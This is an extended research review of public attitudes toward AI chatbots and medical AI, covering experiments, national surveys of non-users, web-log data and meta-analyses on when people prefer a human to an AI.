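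The reply includes figures from a fourth experiment, in which people chose repeatedly among three providers that differed in price, accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and whether they were human or machine. Researchers can use such choices to estimate how much each feature adds to a provider's appeal. Being a machine lowered that appeal by 29.8 points on average, but the standard deviation across participants was 52.2. If people's scores followed a bell curve, about 28% of participants preferred the machine when price and accuracy were equal.

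Greater accuracy added 26.5 points, but the table does not give the size of the increase in accuracy. If it was one step of three percentage points, an AI would need to be about 3.4 percentage points more accurate than a doctor to be equally appealing. If it was the whole range, the AI would need an advantage of about 6.7 percentage points. Outside an experiment, patients rarely see accuracy figures for their doctor or for a chatbot.

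Longoni and colleagues proposed that people are reluctant to use medical AI because of "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will overlook what is particular to the patient. In an article quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Despite diagnostic advances, patients still wary of AI*, they wrote that people see AI care as "suited to treat an average patient". The reluctance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised. Participants in that experiment had read that the human and the computer were equally accurate, so the description did more than make the AI sound more reliable. The reluctance also disappeared when a doctor oversaw the AI's decisions. A later section covers pooled studies that also test whether personal treatment matters.

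In the interviews for *Evaluation of Cancer Survivors' Experience of Using AI-Based Conversational Tools*, every participant preferred to ask a clinician about their cancer, though they felt less need of one for minor matters, such as a small side effect. One explained that clinicians "know more specifically of what's going on with me personally". This is sometimes correct. A clinician who has treated someone for years knows more about the case than a chatbot that has only the patient's last message, so preferring the clinician in that situation is good judgement and not algorithm aversion.

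*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) added a second explanation, that people find an algorithm's decisions hard to understand and wrongly believe they understand how a doctor decides.

### The same advice with three labels

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, asked the same question about chatbots. In two experiments, 2,280 participants read four short exchanges in which a patient asked about giving up smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux. ChatGPT 3.5 had drafted the answers and a doctor had edited them. The researchers told some participants that a doctor had written the answers, others that an AI had, and the rest that a doctor and an AI had written them together.

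People who thought a doctor had written the advice rated it more reliable and empathetic than the other two groups did, by a little under 0.3 standard deviations in the first experiment. All three groups found it equally easy to understand. In the second experiment, with a sample representative of the UK, people were also less willing to follow the advice if they thought an AI had been involved.

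These are all ratings, but the second experiment also came close to measuring whether people would seek advice, by offering them a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers. Of those told the answers came from a doctor, 19.3% saved the link, compared with 18.5% for the AI and 22.9% for the doctor with an AI. These differences could be due to chance. With 410 people in each group, a real gap of up to about six points between the doctor and the AI could have gone undetected. Saving a link also takes little effort and may show only curiosity. Still, the label lowered people's opinion of the advice but did not detectably reduce their interest in the platform.

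The AI model in this study is now several generations old, but that matters little because everyone read the same text. People's reactions to the word "AI" may have changed since 2024, as more of them have used a chatbot for health questions.

As with emotional support, AI's writing raises people's ratings of the advice, while labeling it as AI lowers them. DHInsights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025) describes an experiment in which 300 people who did not know the source rated AI answers as more trustworthy than doctors' answers, even when the AI was wrong.

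### A nurse, an AI nurse and ChatGPT

The most recent experiment of this kind compared the effect of the source with the effect of the advice itself. For *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026), Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg randomly assigned 1,502 American adults in July 2025 to read advice from a registered nurse replying through an online patient portal, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. The wording was the same for all three.

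Each participant read about someone trying to lower their cholesterol and someone with chest discomfort. Half read intuitive advice, such as cutting saturated fat or going straight to the emergency room. The other half read accurate but surprising advice, which endorsed full-fat dairy with fewer carbohydrates, and treatment for acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely.

| | Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | Should the patient follow it? (1 to 4) |
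|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 |
| AI nurse | 3.13 | 3.20 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 |
| Intuitive advice | 3.46 | 3.40 |
| Counterintuitive advice | 3.12 | 3.12 |

In the first column, the human nurse's lead over the two AIs (0.40 and 0.32) was about as large as the lead of intuitive over surprising advice (0.34). In the second column, the lead of intuitive advice (0.28) was nearly twice the nurse's lead (0.16 and 0.14). Landrum and colleagues' conclusion that the source had a modest effect compared with the content of the message therefore fits only the second column. Surprising advice lost more credibility when the stakes were higher, 0.48 points in the chest pain case and 0.20 in the cholesterol case.

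The chest pain result may reflect caution as much as intuition. An unnecessary trip to hospital wastes an evening, but a patient wrongly told to treat acid reflux may die. Five studies summarised in the American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* found that people are less willing to follow an AI when it tells them that nothing is wrong. In Landrum's experiment, though, people were just as wary of following the surprising advice when it came from the human nurse.

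The AI nurse was rated no higher than ChatGPT, so describing the AI as a specialist did not improve its ratings. People who had used generative AI more rated all three sources higher, including the human nurse, so prior use did not predict a particular liking for AI advice.

People who doubted doctors and trusted their own judgement about their health rated the AI nurse as more competent, but they did not rate ChatGPT or the human nurse as more competent. The correlation for the AI nurse was 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in ratings. Landrum told PsyPost that the finding was exploratory and that her team was testing whether it holds (Dolan, 2026, *People trust human nurses more than AI*).

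The experiment did not measure whether anyone would avoid an AI, because participants judged advice to a fictional patient and had no choice of source. All three sources also scored above the midpoint for competence and trustworthiness.

### Chatbot or search engine

Studies of what people do with their own health questions are rarer, and they suggest that most people still start with a search engine. *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews* cites a survey of 2,002 American adults in which 32.6% had used a chatbot or similar tool for health questions. Of these, 62% still usually went to a search engine first and 14% went to the AI first, so about one adult in 20 started with the AI. The two-thirds who had never used AI for health were not necessarily avoiding it. In a second survey, of 2,406 people, those who used ChatGPT for health information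 were 33 years old on average, compared with 39 for those who did not.

Patients who have tried a chatbot often rate it above a search engine. For *Evaluating interactions of patients with large language models for medical information*, Carl, Haggenmüller and colleagues (2025) enrolled 300 people who were preparing for surgery at a urology clinic in Mannheim. The patients' median age was 64, and only 8% had used a chatbot for a medical question before. Each patient spoke to a GPT-4 chatbot on a tablet, asking about their own condition. Afterwards, 53% agreed that it had answered better than a search engine, and 64% were interested in using a chatbot for medical information in future.

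Only eight of the 300 patients failed to finish, compared with half of the chatbot group in the German experiment by Ulloa and colleagues. The 300 had already agreed to try a chatbot, so the most reluctant patients were excluded. But they were also older, had a member of staff beside them and did not have to copy a web address. The contrast supports the view that unfamiliar steps led many of Ulloa's participants to drop out.

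When asked whether the chatbot's answers were better than a urologist's, about 70% of patients chose the neutral answer. About 21% disagreed, which leaves roughly 9% who agreed. The paper's summary reports that patients rated urologists higher, which makes the result sound much clearer than it was. Patients with more education and those who had used a chatbot before were more likely to disagree.

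This seems to conflict with the German experiment, where less educated people and those new to chatbots avoided the task most, but the two studies measured different things. A graduate who uses chatbots every day may know from experience how often they make mistakes. Education and prior use can therefore make people more likely to consult an AI but less likely to rate it above a doctor.

### Clinician or AI

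No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have offered patients an AI or a clinician for a real complaint and then given them the one they chose. The closest evidence is what people say they would choose, and their answers depend on the task.

In *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Diabetes Self-Management*, patients could pick an AI, a clinician or both for each task in their care. Half preferred the AI for collecting and tracking their data, and a third preferred it for interpreting the data. Thirty-five percent preferred the clinician for treatment decisions, and 48% did for personal reflection. Patients who thought AI useful were more likely to choose it for four of the tasks, including treatment decisions. Those who had a good relationship with their clinician were less likely to choose it for treatment decisions.

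If that relationship matters, people's answers will depend on which doctor they imagine. *AI as Doctors*, a registered experiment with no published results yet, is designed to test something like this. Its participants choose between an AI and a doctor at changing prices until they switch, and the design can specify either their usual doctor or a new one.

People may also give up better information to keep a doctor. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality in Doctor-Supervised Use*, a study of consent consultations before surgery, participants preferred a doctor who gave poorer information to an AI that gave much better information. Pezzo and Beckstead found the opposite in Longoni's data, where participants preferred the better provider. The wording probably explains part of the difference, since participants in the consent study were told that the AI option meant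 no contact with a doctor, while Longoni's participants compared two accuracy figures.

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much people value a doctor's presence when an AI makes the diagnosis. They asked 3,000 American adults to imagine having a rash that an AI would diagnose from a photograph. Each person chose between two versions of the visit six times, with the details varied at random.

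| Change to the visit | Increase in the chance of choosing it |
|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist, instead of worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 points |
| AI as good as a general practitioner, instead of worse | 19.1 points |
| Clinician present | 18.4 points |
| Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration | 11.1 points |
| Certification by the local hospital | 7.8 points |

People chose about 59% of the visits with a clinician and 41% of those without, a gap of 18.4 points. Having a clinician in the room affected their choices about as much as raising a poor AI to the level of a general practitioner. Men and women gave these features similar weight, although women trusted the AI visits less overall. The study cannot show how many people would avoid medical AI, because every visit included it.

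### Doctors who use AI

Some patients may avoid a doctor because the doctor uses AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated their willingness to make an appointment with a doctor. The average rating was 3.61 when nothing mentioned AI, 3.32 when the doctor used AI only for administration, 3.16 for diagnosis, and 3.15 for treatment. Participants only stated their willingness and did not have to book.

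When asked directly, by contrast, most patients favour AI-assisted care. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 62% of 12,652 patients viewed the use of AI to assist diagnosis in health facilities positively. Knowledge of AI strongly predicted support, which was 80% among self-described experts and 46% among those who knew nothing about it. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care*, a review, reports that most cancer patients prefer a doctor who uses AI to a doctor or an AI alone. In one study it covers, 166 of 199 patients chose AI-assisted screening.

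The conflict may come from how the question is asked. Someone who reads that a particular doctor uses AI may wonder why the doctor needs it, while someone who compares a doctor with and without AI is more likely to think of it as a second check. This would also explain why a doctor's involvement did not improve the AI's ratings in the experiments by Reis and colleagues, where each person saw a single label, but raised uptake in Bracic's, where people compared visits side by side. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a Gallup poll that fits Bracic's result. Patients were more open to AI making decisions about their care than clinicians assumed, mainly if a human oversaw it.

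## Surveys and tracking of people who do not use chatbots

National surveys reach people that experiments with online volunteers tend to miss, including many who have never used a chatbot. About half of U.S. adults say they never use one.

The Pew Research Center surveyed a representative panel of 5,119 American adults between 17 and 23 February 2026. *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51% said they never use a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. The share was 34% among people under 30, 39% among those aged 30 to 49, 58% among those aged 50 to 64 and 77% among those 65 and over. It was 29% among Asian adults, a figure that covers only English speakers, and between 50% and 54% among Hispanic, Black and White adults.

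Pew gave the non-users five possible reasons and asked whether each was a major reason, a minor reason or not a reason. The last column below shows the non-users who called each reason major as a share of all American adults.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Major or minor reason | Major reason, as a share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 83% | 31% |
| Worried about how their personal information will be used | 54% | 79% | 28% |
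| Don't trust the accuracy of the answers | 45% | 76% | 23% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 55% | 15% |
| Think others will judge them for it | 3% | 14% | 2% |

Among non-users, 67% thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, including 40% who said "not at all likely". Another 16% thought it somewhat likely, 5% thought it very or extremely likely, and 12% were not sure.

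### How much of this is avoidance?

Ulloa and colleagues define an avoider as someone who does not use a chatbot despite having both the opportunity and a reason to. Pew did not ask non-users whether they had any task that a chatbot could help with, so its figures can only set rough limits on how many of them are avoiders.

If "not interested" means having no need, the avoiders would be among the 40% of non-users who did not call lack of interest a major reason, or about 20% of all adults. The number of avoiders would be smaller than that, because some of that 40% don't know how to use a chatbot.

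But people can also lose interest in something because they distrust it. Someone who believes that chatbots make things up has little reason to be curious about them, and would report both distrust and lack of interest. At least 14% of non-users gave both lack of interest and privacy as major reasons, since 60% and 54% add up to 114%. The real overlap is probably much larger, but Pew has not published it. If many non-users are uninterested because they distrust chatbots, avoidance could be well above 20% of adults.

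The German experiment allows another rough estimate, because it gave people access to a chatbot and offered them money to use it. Among participants who had not used a chatbot before, 63% avoided the Perplexity task and 40% avoided the web search, a gap of 23 percentage points. If American non-users behaved the same way, about 12% of all adults would be avoiding chatbots in particular. That is probably too low for 2026, since many of the Germans who were just slow to start in 2023 will have tried a chatbot by now, and the remaining non-users are likely to be more reluctant.

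### The same question in other countries

Europeans who do not use generative AI also commonly say they have no need for it, but far fewer cite privacy. In 2025, national statistics offices surveyed about 330,000 people aged 16 to 74 for Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, according to Our World in Data. The surveys asked whether they had used generative AI in the past three months to create content such as text or images. Industries.ma's *Artificial intelligence* reports that 32.7% had, rising to 63.8% among those aged 16 to 24. In Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals*, 64% of the non-users said they had no need, 14% were unsure how to use the tools, 9% did not know about them and 7% were worried about privacy or security.

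Spain's national statistics office, INE, reports nearly the same figure for lack of need (67.1%) but six times the European figure for privacy (43.8%). Its percentages add up to more than 200%, so people must have been able to give several reasons. The European percentages add up to 94% without the "other" category, which suggests that most people gave only one.

| Survey of non-users | Reasons per person | No need or interest | Don't know how | Privacy or security |
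|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2026 | Several (major reasons only) | 60% | 29% | 54% |
| European Union, 2025 | Apparently one | 64% | 14% | 7% |
| Spain | Several | 67% | 43% | 44% |

It seems that many non-users will say they worry about privacy but few would call it their main concern. Someone with no use for a chatbot can sincerely dislike handing over personal data without that being the reason they don't use one. The 54% in Pew's survey is therefore a poor estimate of how many Americans would start using chatbots if their privacy were secure.

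Part of the difference may be national. *Consumers Report Varying Reasons For Not Using Generative AI* (Chee-Read, 2025) summarises a survey by the consultancy Forrester in which the most common reason worldwide was having had no reason to use it. The second most common was lack of skill in France and Spain, but lack of trust in North America, the United Kingdom and Australia. ING's *AI monthly*, a bank's analysis of the European data, also ranks Spain first in the eurozone for people who did not know how to use generative AI. If the Spanish survey accepted more answers per person than the others, some of that lead comes from the questionnaire.

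The European Commission's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform gives the share of non-users with no need for generative AI as 39% and the share worried about privacy as 4%. All its figures are around 60% of Eurostat's, as one would expect if they were shares of everyone surveyed rather than of non-users, since about two-thirds had not used generative AI and some of those were not online at all. If so, about one European in 25 both went without generative AI and gave privacy as the reason.

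### Who gives which reason in Japan

Atsushi Nakagomi, Noriyuki Abe and Takahiro Tabuchi surveyed 13,367 adult internet users across Japan in January 2025 and found that 21.3% had used generative AI in the past year. Non-users could choose one or more of nine reasons for not using it, according to Chiba University's press release on the study, *生成 AI を使う人・使わない人の違いが明らかに* (2026). The most common were having no need for it (39.9%; Ulloa and colleagues give 39.5%) and not knowing how to use it (18.5%).

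These figures also depend on the questionnaire. The market-research firm GMO Research & AI (2025) found that 68.0% of Japanese non-users saw no necessity for generative AI and 36.2% found it hard to understand or use. Both figures are far above Nakagomi's for the same country and year. The 28-point difference between the two surveys is larger than most of the differences between countries, so ranking countries by how many people "don't need" AI would mean little.

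Comparing groups within one survey is safer than comparing results across surveys. Nakagomi and colleagues found that younger non-users tended to say that no service appealed to them, while middle-aged and older people more often said that they did not know how to use AI, worried about security or lacked a suitable set-up. Men were less likely than women to say they had no need for AI, and more likely to say that the services were unattractive or of doubtful quality. People with low digital literacy (the ability to use digital technology and judge the information it provides) more often said that they did not know how to use AI or could not change their habits.

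A single figure for non-use therefore combines a 25-year-old who has looked at ChatGPT and was not impressed with a 70-year-old who would not know where to begin and may never have had a real opportunity to use it.

The researchers also compared users with non-users, holding the other characteristics constant. People aged 18 to 54 were 1.4 to 1.7 times as likely to use generative AI as people aged 75 and over. Men were 1.8 times as likely as women. University graduates were 1.4 times as likely, and students 1.9 times as likely, as their comparison groups. Daily smartphone users and daily social media users were each about 1.9 times as likely as less frequent users.

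Age matters less in this analysis of the Japanese survey than Pew's figures suggest. Pew found that Americans under 30 were almost three times as likely to use chatbots as those 65 and over, but its comparison does not adjust for other differences between the age groups. Much of the age gap probably arises because older people have different digital habits and are rarely students. The Japanese and Pew results are only loosely comparable, since they come from different countries and the Japanese survey ran online and missed the people least likely to use AI.

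### What the German web logs show

People may misreport whether they use AI, so records of their behavior are a useful check. Kacperski, Ulloa and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics of ChatGPT users from Germany*, combined a survey of 1,367 members of a German panel with records of the websites they visited between December 2022 and October 2023, ChatGPT's first 11 months. Only 161 of them (11.8%) visited ChatGPT, and half of those did so four times or fewer.

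The researchers estimated how much an increase of one standard deviation in each characteristic changed the odds of visiting at least once. Their model implies that someone average on every characteristic had about a 5% chance of visiting. The odds ratios convert into the following chances.

| Person | Odds ratio | Chance of opening ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average on everything | | 4.8% |
| About 13 years older, otherwise average | 0.51 | 2.5% |
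| One standard deviation more educated, otherwise average | 1.23 | 5.8% |
| One standard deviation more time online, otherwise average | 2.53 | 11.2% |

Time spent online was the strongest predictor of chatbot use. Age had a strong effect even among people who spent equal time online, and education had a weak one (the 95% confidence interval for its odds ratio runs from 1.02 to 1.48). Gender and income had no detectable effect. The gender result conflicts with the large gender gap in Japan. Kacperski and colleagues suggest that their other variables, such as political knowledge, may account for some of the influence of gender and income.

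Among the 161 people who opened ChatGPT, older people returned less often, but how often people returned did not differ detectably by education. With so few visitors, the study could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result fits the German experiment, in which less educated people more often failed to do the chatbot task. Education may matter more for whether people try a chatbot than for whether they keep using it.

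The two German studies share three authors and used the same panel company, so they do not independently confirm each other. The logs cover only personal devices and missed people who used ChatGPT at work, which may be why people with full-time jobs appeared less likely to use it. The studies also do not show why people did or did not use ChatGPT, because Kacperski's team had written the questionnaire for another project and included no questions about AI.

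### People who know less about AI

In a survey of 301 online panel members reported in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025), 64% expected the people who understand AI best to be the keenest to use it, while 17% expected the opposite. All 36 executives surveyed at a large European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

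Seven studies by Tully and colleagues mostly found the opposite. They measured AI literacy with a multiple-choice test of 17 or 25 questions on topics such as how AI works, where companies use it and what rules apply, so the score reflects what people know rather than how knowledgeable they feel. The effects of scoring one standard deviation higher can be calculated for four of the studies.

| Participants | What they rated | Difference for a higher score |
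|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use generative AI for four written assignments (1 to 5) | −0.2 |
| 401 online workers | How often they had used five kinds of AI tool in six months (1 to 5) | −0.2 |
| 1,006 Americans, matched to the population | Preference for an AI over a human for five tasks, such as inventing a funny story (1 to 7) | −0.5 |
| 1,000 members of an online panel | General openness to AI products (1 to 7) | −0.1 |

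The link between AI literacy and preferences has the same direction across the studies, but its strength varies greatly. AI literacy accounts for about 10% of the variation in preferences in the third study and about 0.5% in the fourth.

Tully and colleagues attribute the link to a sense of magic. People who scored lower agreed more often that AI seems like wizardry, and felt more awe at it. Yet they rated AI as less capable than high scorers did, and feared its effects on humanity more. Low scorers were more willing than high scorers to give an AI tasks that seemed to call for human qualities, such as a sense of humour, but the pattern reversed for tasks that called for something like calculation.

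Careless answers may account for some of this. Someone who clicks at random will fail the AI test and end up near the middle of each rating scale. If attentive people mostly want a human to write a funny story and a machine to do sums, random clickers will look keener than others on AI for the story and less keen on it for the sums, which is the pattern Tully's team found. Among the undergraduates, 42% failed an attention check, and they tended to score lower on the AI test, but the result held without them. In the study of past use, it also held after the researchers controlled for scores on a general knowledge quiz, which careless people would have failed. Carelessness probably strengthens the link but doesn't explain all of it.

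Tully also compared 27 countries and found that those with more AI expertise were less enthusiastic about AI. Expertise was measured by indicators such as AI job titles and online courses, so it describes a country's specialists more than its public. The coefficient shrank by about 40% when the researchers controlled for national development.

Preferring a person for a task is also different from not using chatbots, and only the study of online workers measured use. Everyone in it already earned money through a website, so the sample lacks people who don't know how to get started, whom knowledge might help most.

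### University teachers who refuse

Highly educated people are more likely to use chatbots, but those who refuse often have reasons that training would not remove. *Opting Out of AI* (Shata, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 294 humanities and social science teachers at two American public universities, 99 of whom did not use generative AI. In open-ended answers, some of these non-users gave practical reasons, such as having no time to learn or seeing nothing to gain. Others objected on principle, saying that work under their name should be their own, that AI exploits artists and underpaid workers, or that it would erode human thought. One wrote, "I do not want human creativity and intellectual thought outsourced to computers."

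Shata does not report how many teachers gave each kind of reason. *Conducting Eating Disorder Research in the Era of Generative AI* reports these numbers for a smaller group, 48 researchers who had not used AI in their research. Of these, 66.7% preferred human-led thinking and writing, 64.6% worried about undermining originality, and 39.6% were unfamiliar with the tools or had not considered them. Only two of the 48 (4.2%) were concerned about their reputation, close to the 3% of Pew's non-users who gave fear of judgement as a major reason.

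Educated people do not necessarily avoid AI on principle. *Health Professional Students' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence During Clinical Placements* reports on 184 students who did not use AI on their hospital placements. Their most common reasons were having no need (32.1%), not knowing best practice (20.7%) and not being interested (18.5%). The survey did not list ethical objections, so students who had them could only choose "other", which 13.6% chose. Pew's list of five reasons also left out ethical objections, so its figures cannot show how many Americans refuse on principle.

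### Do stated reasons match what predicts behaviour?

A reason that non-users give for avoiding chatbots explains little if users share it. Shata's survey is helpful because users and non-users answered the same questions about their concerns.

| Teachers who called it a major concern | Non-users | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 72.7% | 43.1% |
| Plagiarism | 68.7% | 54.9% |
| Accuracy | 57.6% | 61.0% |
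| Privacy | 43.4% | 42.6% |

Teachers who used AI were as worried about accuracy and privacy as those who did not. The two groups differed in how much they worried about originality, which fits the principled objections in their written answers. These teachers are a small and unusual group, but the result casts doubt on how much worries about privacy and accuracy explain why people in Pew's survey don't use chatbots. Pew did not report whether Americans who use chatbots have the same worries.

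Shata's statistical test supports the hypothesis that non-users worry more than users, although Shata rejected it. Shata concluded that users were more concerned overall because their average score was higher (1.94 against 1.77). But the averages can be reproduced from the percentages only if 1 stands for a major concern and 4 for none, so a lower score means more concern.

Not knowing how to use chatbots seems to matter more than people admit. It ranked fourth among the major reasons in Pew's survey, but non-users in Shata's sample were less comfortable with technology than users, and the more comfortable non-users were more likely to intend to start using AI. In Japan, digital literacy predicted use. In the German experiment, people who avoided the chatbot differed from the others more in whether they felt able to use one than in how much they trusted it. People may find it easier to say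 they aren't interested than to say they don't know how.

Lack of need, in contrast, seems to be a real reason for many. Students, who have essays to write, use AI more than others in both Europe and Japan. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, reports that 58.1% of people who speak a language other than English at home use generative AI, compared with 40.5% of those who speak only English. The first group may use it more because it can translate for them.

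These findings also show why researchers should not use education, literacy and prior use as proxies for one another. In Germany and Japan, education and digital skills are both associated with more use, and digital skills partly explain the link with education. Among the online workers in Tully's study, those who knew more about how AI works used it slightly less, although they were readier to adopt technology in general. In a survey of non-users, prior use is not a useful predictor because all respondents have little or none.

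Lack of experience may keep people from starting. *Learning to Adopt Generative AI* (2024) describes a "belief trap", in which people who underrate ChatGPT don't use it and so never find out that they were wrong. People who answer "no need" may therefore be sincere but sometimes mistaken. *Exploring Information Access in Aging Populations and Those With Dementia*, a survey of older people in Britain, some of them with dementia, offers a hint of this. Respondents who did not use AI generally explained that they knew too little about it. One wrote that they had thought AI was for school and university work but, having read a full explanation, planned to look into it.

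Experience with generative AI can also lead people to refuse it. *Resistance to Generative AI* examines why experienced users sometimes decide against using it. Researchers cannot detect these decisions by asking whether people "ever" use a chatbot.

People who do not use chatbots may underestimate how likely they are to start. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reported in 2024 that 9.1% of people in Japan had used generative AI, and by its next annual report the figure was 26.7%, according to the Associated Press of Pakistan. On those numbers, almost one in five Japanese non-users started within about a year, while only one in 20 of Pew's non-users thought it very or extremely likely that they would. The ministry's samples may include too many keen users, since its second report put use in the United States at 68.8%, far above the 49% that Pew found later. Pew draws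 its respondents from a standing panel, so it could test these predictions by asking the same people again in February 2027.

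## Pooled studies of when people prefer a person

In the experiments and surveys so far, the share of people who prefer a person to an AI ranges from 22% of the Philippine job applicants who had a choice to about 70% of the customers Kagan and colleagues surveyed in 2023. The kind of task probably explains some of that range, and a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies, can estimate how much.

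*AI aversion or appreciation*, by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues, pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants, all comparing reactions to an AI with reactions to a human. The pooled studies include those by Dietvorst and Logg that introduced the terms "algorithm aversion" and "algorithm appreciation".

The researchers expressed each result as Cohen's d, the difference between the average reactions to the AI and to the human, divided by the standard deviation. A positive d means that people preferred the AI. The supplementary tables imply an average of about −0.26 across all the studies, a mild preference for humans. With a difference of that size, if one person rates a human and another rates an AI, the human gets the higher rating about 57% of the time.

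### The two conditions

Qin and colleagues propose that people prefer an AI to a person only if the AI seems more capable at the task and the task doesn't seem to call for personal treatment, and that they otherwise prefer the person.

To test this, coders rated 93 kinds of decision on both points, and the researchers sorted the studies into four groups. The table leaves out eight outliers. Its last column gives the range in which four in five similar studies should fall.

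| AI seems more capable | Task seems to need personal treatment | Results | Average d | Expected range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 106 | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | 27 | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| No | Yes | 181 | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | 92 | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

With the outliers included, the three groups that favoured humans averaged −0.50.

MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* includes predicting a product's sales and diagnosing skin cancer among its example tasks. Many people would expect software to predict sales better than a manager, and a product has no personal circumstances to consider, so the rule predicts that they will prefer the AI. Software can match or beat a doctor at diagnosing skin cancer, but patients want someone to consider their particular case, so the rule predicts that they will prefer the doctor. Longoni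 and colleagues described the same concern as a fear of being treated as an average case.

The average moved towards humans by 0.71 when the task needed personal treatment, by 0.74 when the AI seemed less capable, and by 0.63 when both were true. This fits the claim that people prefer an AI only when neither is true. If each shortcoming simply added to people's reluctance, the shift should have been about twice as large when both were present.

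People also favoured AI more when it was a physical robot, when they rated it without rating a human as well, and in countries with low unemployment. In MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), Lu suggests that people who fear losing their jobs to AI are less likely to welcome it. Aversion was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use. In the German experiment, less educated people avoided the chatbot most, but the two findings are compatible because a difference between countries need not hold between people within one country.

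### Where the rule fails

Effects vary widely within each group. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about one in five studies of tasks that meet both conditions would still find a preference for humans. Where the AI seemed less capable, a slightly smaller share of studies would find a preference for AI. The rule predicts the average of many studies better than it predicts the result for any particular service.

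Skin cancer is a doubtful example of people preferring a person because they need personal treatment. Participants in Longoni's experiments leaned towards the AI for screening when it was clearly more accurate.

Job interviews fit the rule even less well. MIT lists them among the contexts where people resist AI because they want someone to recognise their circumstances, yet 78% of the Philippine applicants who made a choice chose the AI interviewer. One could defend the rule by arguing that a first interview for a call-centre job follows a script and needs little personal treatment, but that means reclassifying the task after seeing the result. A fair test needs the people making the choice to rate the task beforehand.

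In the meta-analysis, coders made the ratings instead. MIT Sloan points out that people can disagree about the same task. A recruiter, for example, may think screening CVs is impersonal while the applicants find it very personal. The coders' ratings could not capture that disagreement.

The rule also assumes that people want personal attention, but two other meta-analyses show that it can put them off. *The Robot Human Paradox* (2025) pooled 62 studies of service robots. Customers generally responded less well to robots than to human staff, but they responded better to robots when the service was embarrassing. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI aversion in tourism*, found that aversion weakened or reversed in highly embarrassing situations, where travellers benefit from not being judged. In Shi's experiments, participants who chose to discuss their emotions with an AI also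 expected it to be less judgemental. Lu does not claim that capability and personal treatment are the only things that matter.

Qin and colleagues tested alternatives to the two conditions, replacing the need for personal treatment with how emotional the task was, and capability with how analytical it was. None of the combinations they tried identified a group of tasks for which people clearly preferred AI. So the two original conditions describe these studies better than some obvious alternatives, though they leave much of the variation unexplained.

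### What the pooled studies measured

The articles that Qin and colleagues list all date from 2022 or earlier, so the meta-analysis contains essentially no evidence on ChatGPT or its successors. Many are about forecasts, robots, self-driving cars, automated news and hiring software, and a few go back to 2000. The theory may still apply to current chatbots, but many tasks will have moved from the "less capable" groups to the "more capable" ones since the studies were done.

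Most research of this kind uses imagined situations. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) pooled 287 results from 119,358 people, and only seven of the results came from real-world settings. It classed 160 results as behavioural, but counted intentions to use AI as well as actual use. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela) pooled 440 results. Only 67 measured actual behaviour, 52 came from studies in which participants had a real incentive, and 21 came from the field.

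Qin's and Zehnle's analyses conflict on whether it matters if studies measure attitudes or behaviour. Li and colleagues found no significant difference between attitudes (−0.12) and behaviour (−0.17). In Zehnle's data, aversion shrank overall as studies became more realistic, but real behaviour, real incentives and field settings each made no significant difference on their own. If measuring behaviour instead of attitudes changes the average, the change is probably small.

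*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies in which people dealt with either a human or a machine that performed equally well. Participants who only imagined the encounter rated the machine well below the human on rapport, empathy and similar qualities (−0.71), but there was no detectable difference when the encounter took place (0.08). Only five studies used imagined encounters, and they may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, the gap suggests that people's reactions to a described chatbot may not match their reactions to a working one.

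Publication bias, the tendency of journals to print striking results, can exaggerate a pooled average. Qin and colleagues say it may exist for tasks where the AI seemed less capable and personal treatment seemed necessary. They doubt that researchers held back weak results, because the results that appear to be missing are large ones. Published studies of these tasks showed 0.83 more aversion than unpublished ones, but for tasks where the AI seemed capable and personal treatment seemed necessary, published studies showed 0.82 less. These comparisons probably rest on very few unpublished studies, since only two of the pooled articles are listed as preprints or working papers.

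### Does the preference for people persist?

The other two meta-analyses also found a mild average preference for humans (−0.21 for Zehnle and −0.15 for Li). In the studies Zehnle and colleagues pooled, the preference shrank from −0.42 for 2015 to 2019 to −0.12 from 2020 onwards. They describe aversion as approaching zero in recent years, but this fits judgements about how well AI performs (0.02) better than behavioural responses, which still favoured humans (−0.19). People may have stopped thinking that AI is worse without becoming equally willing to use it.

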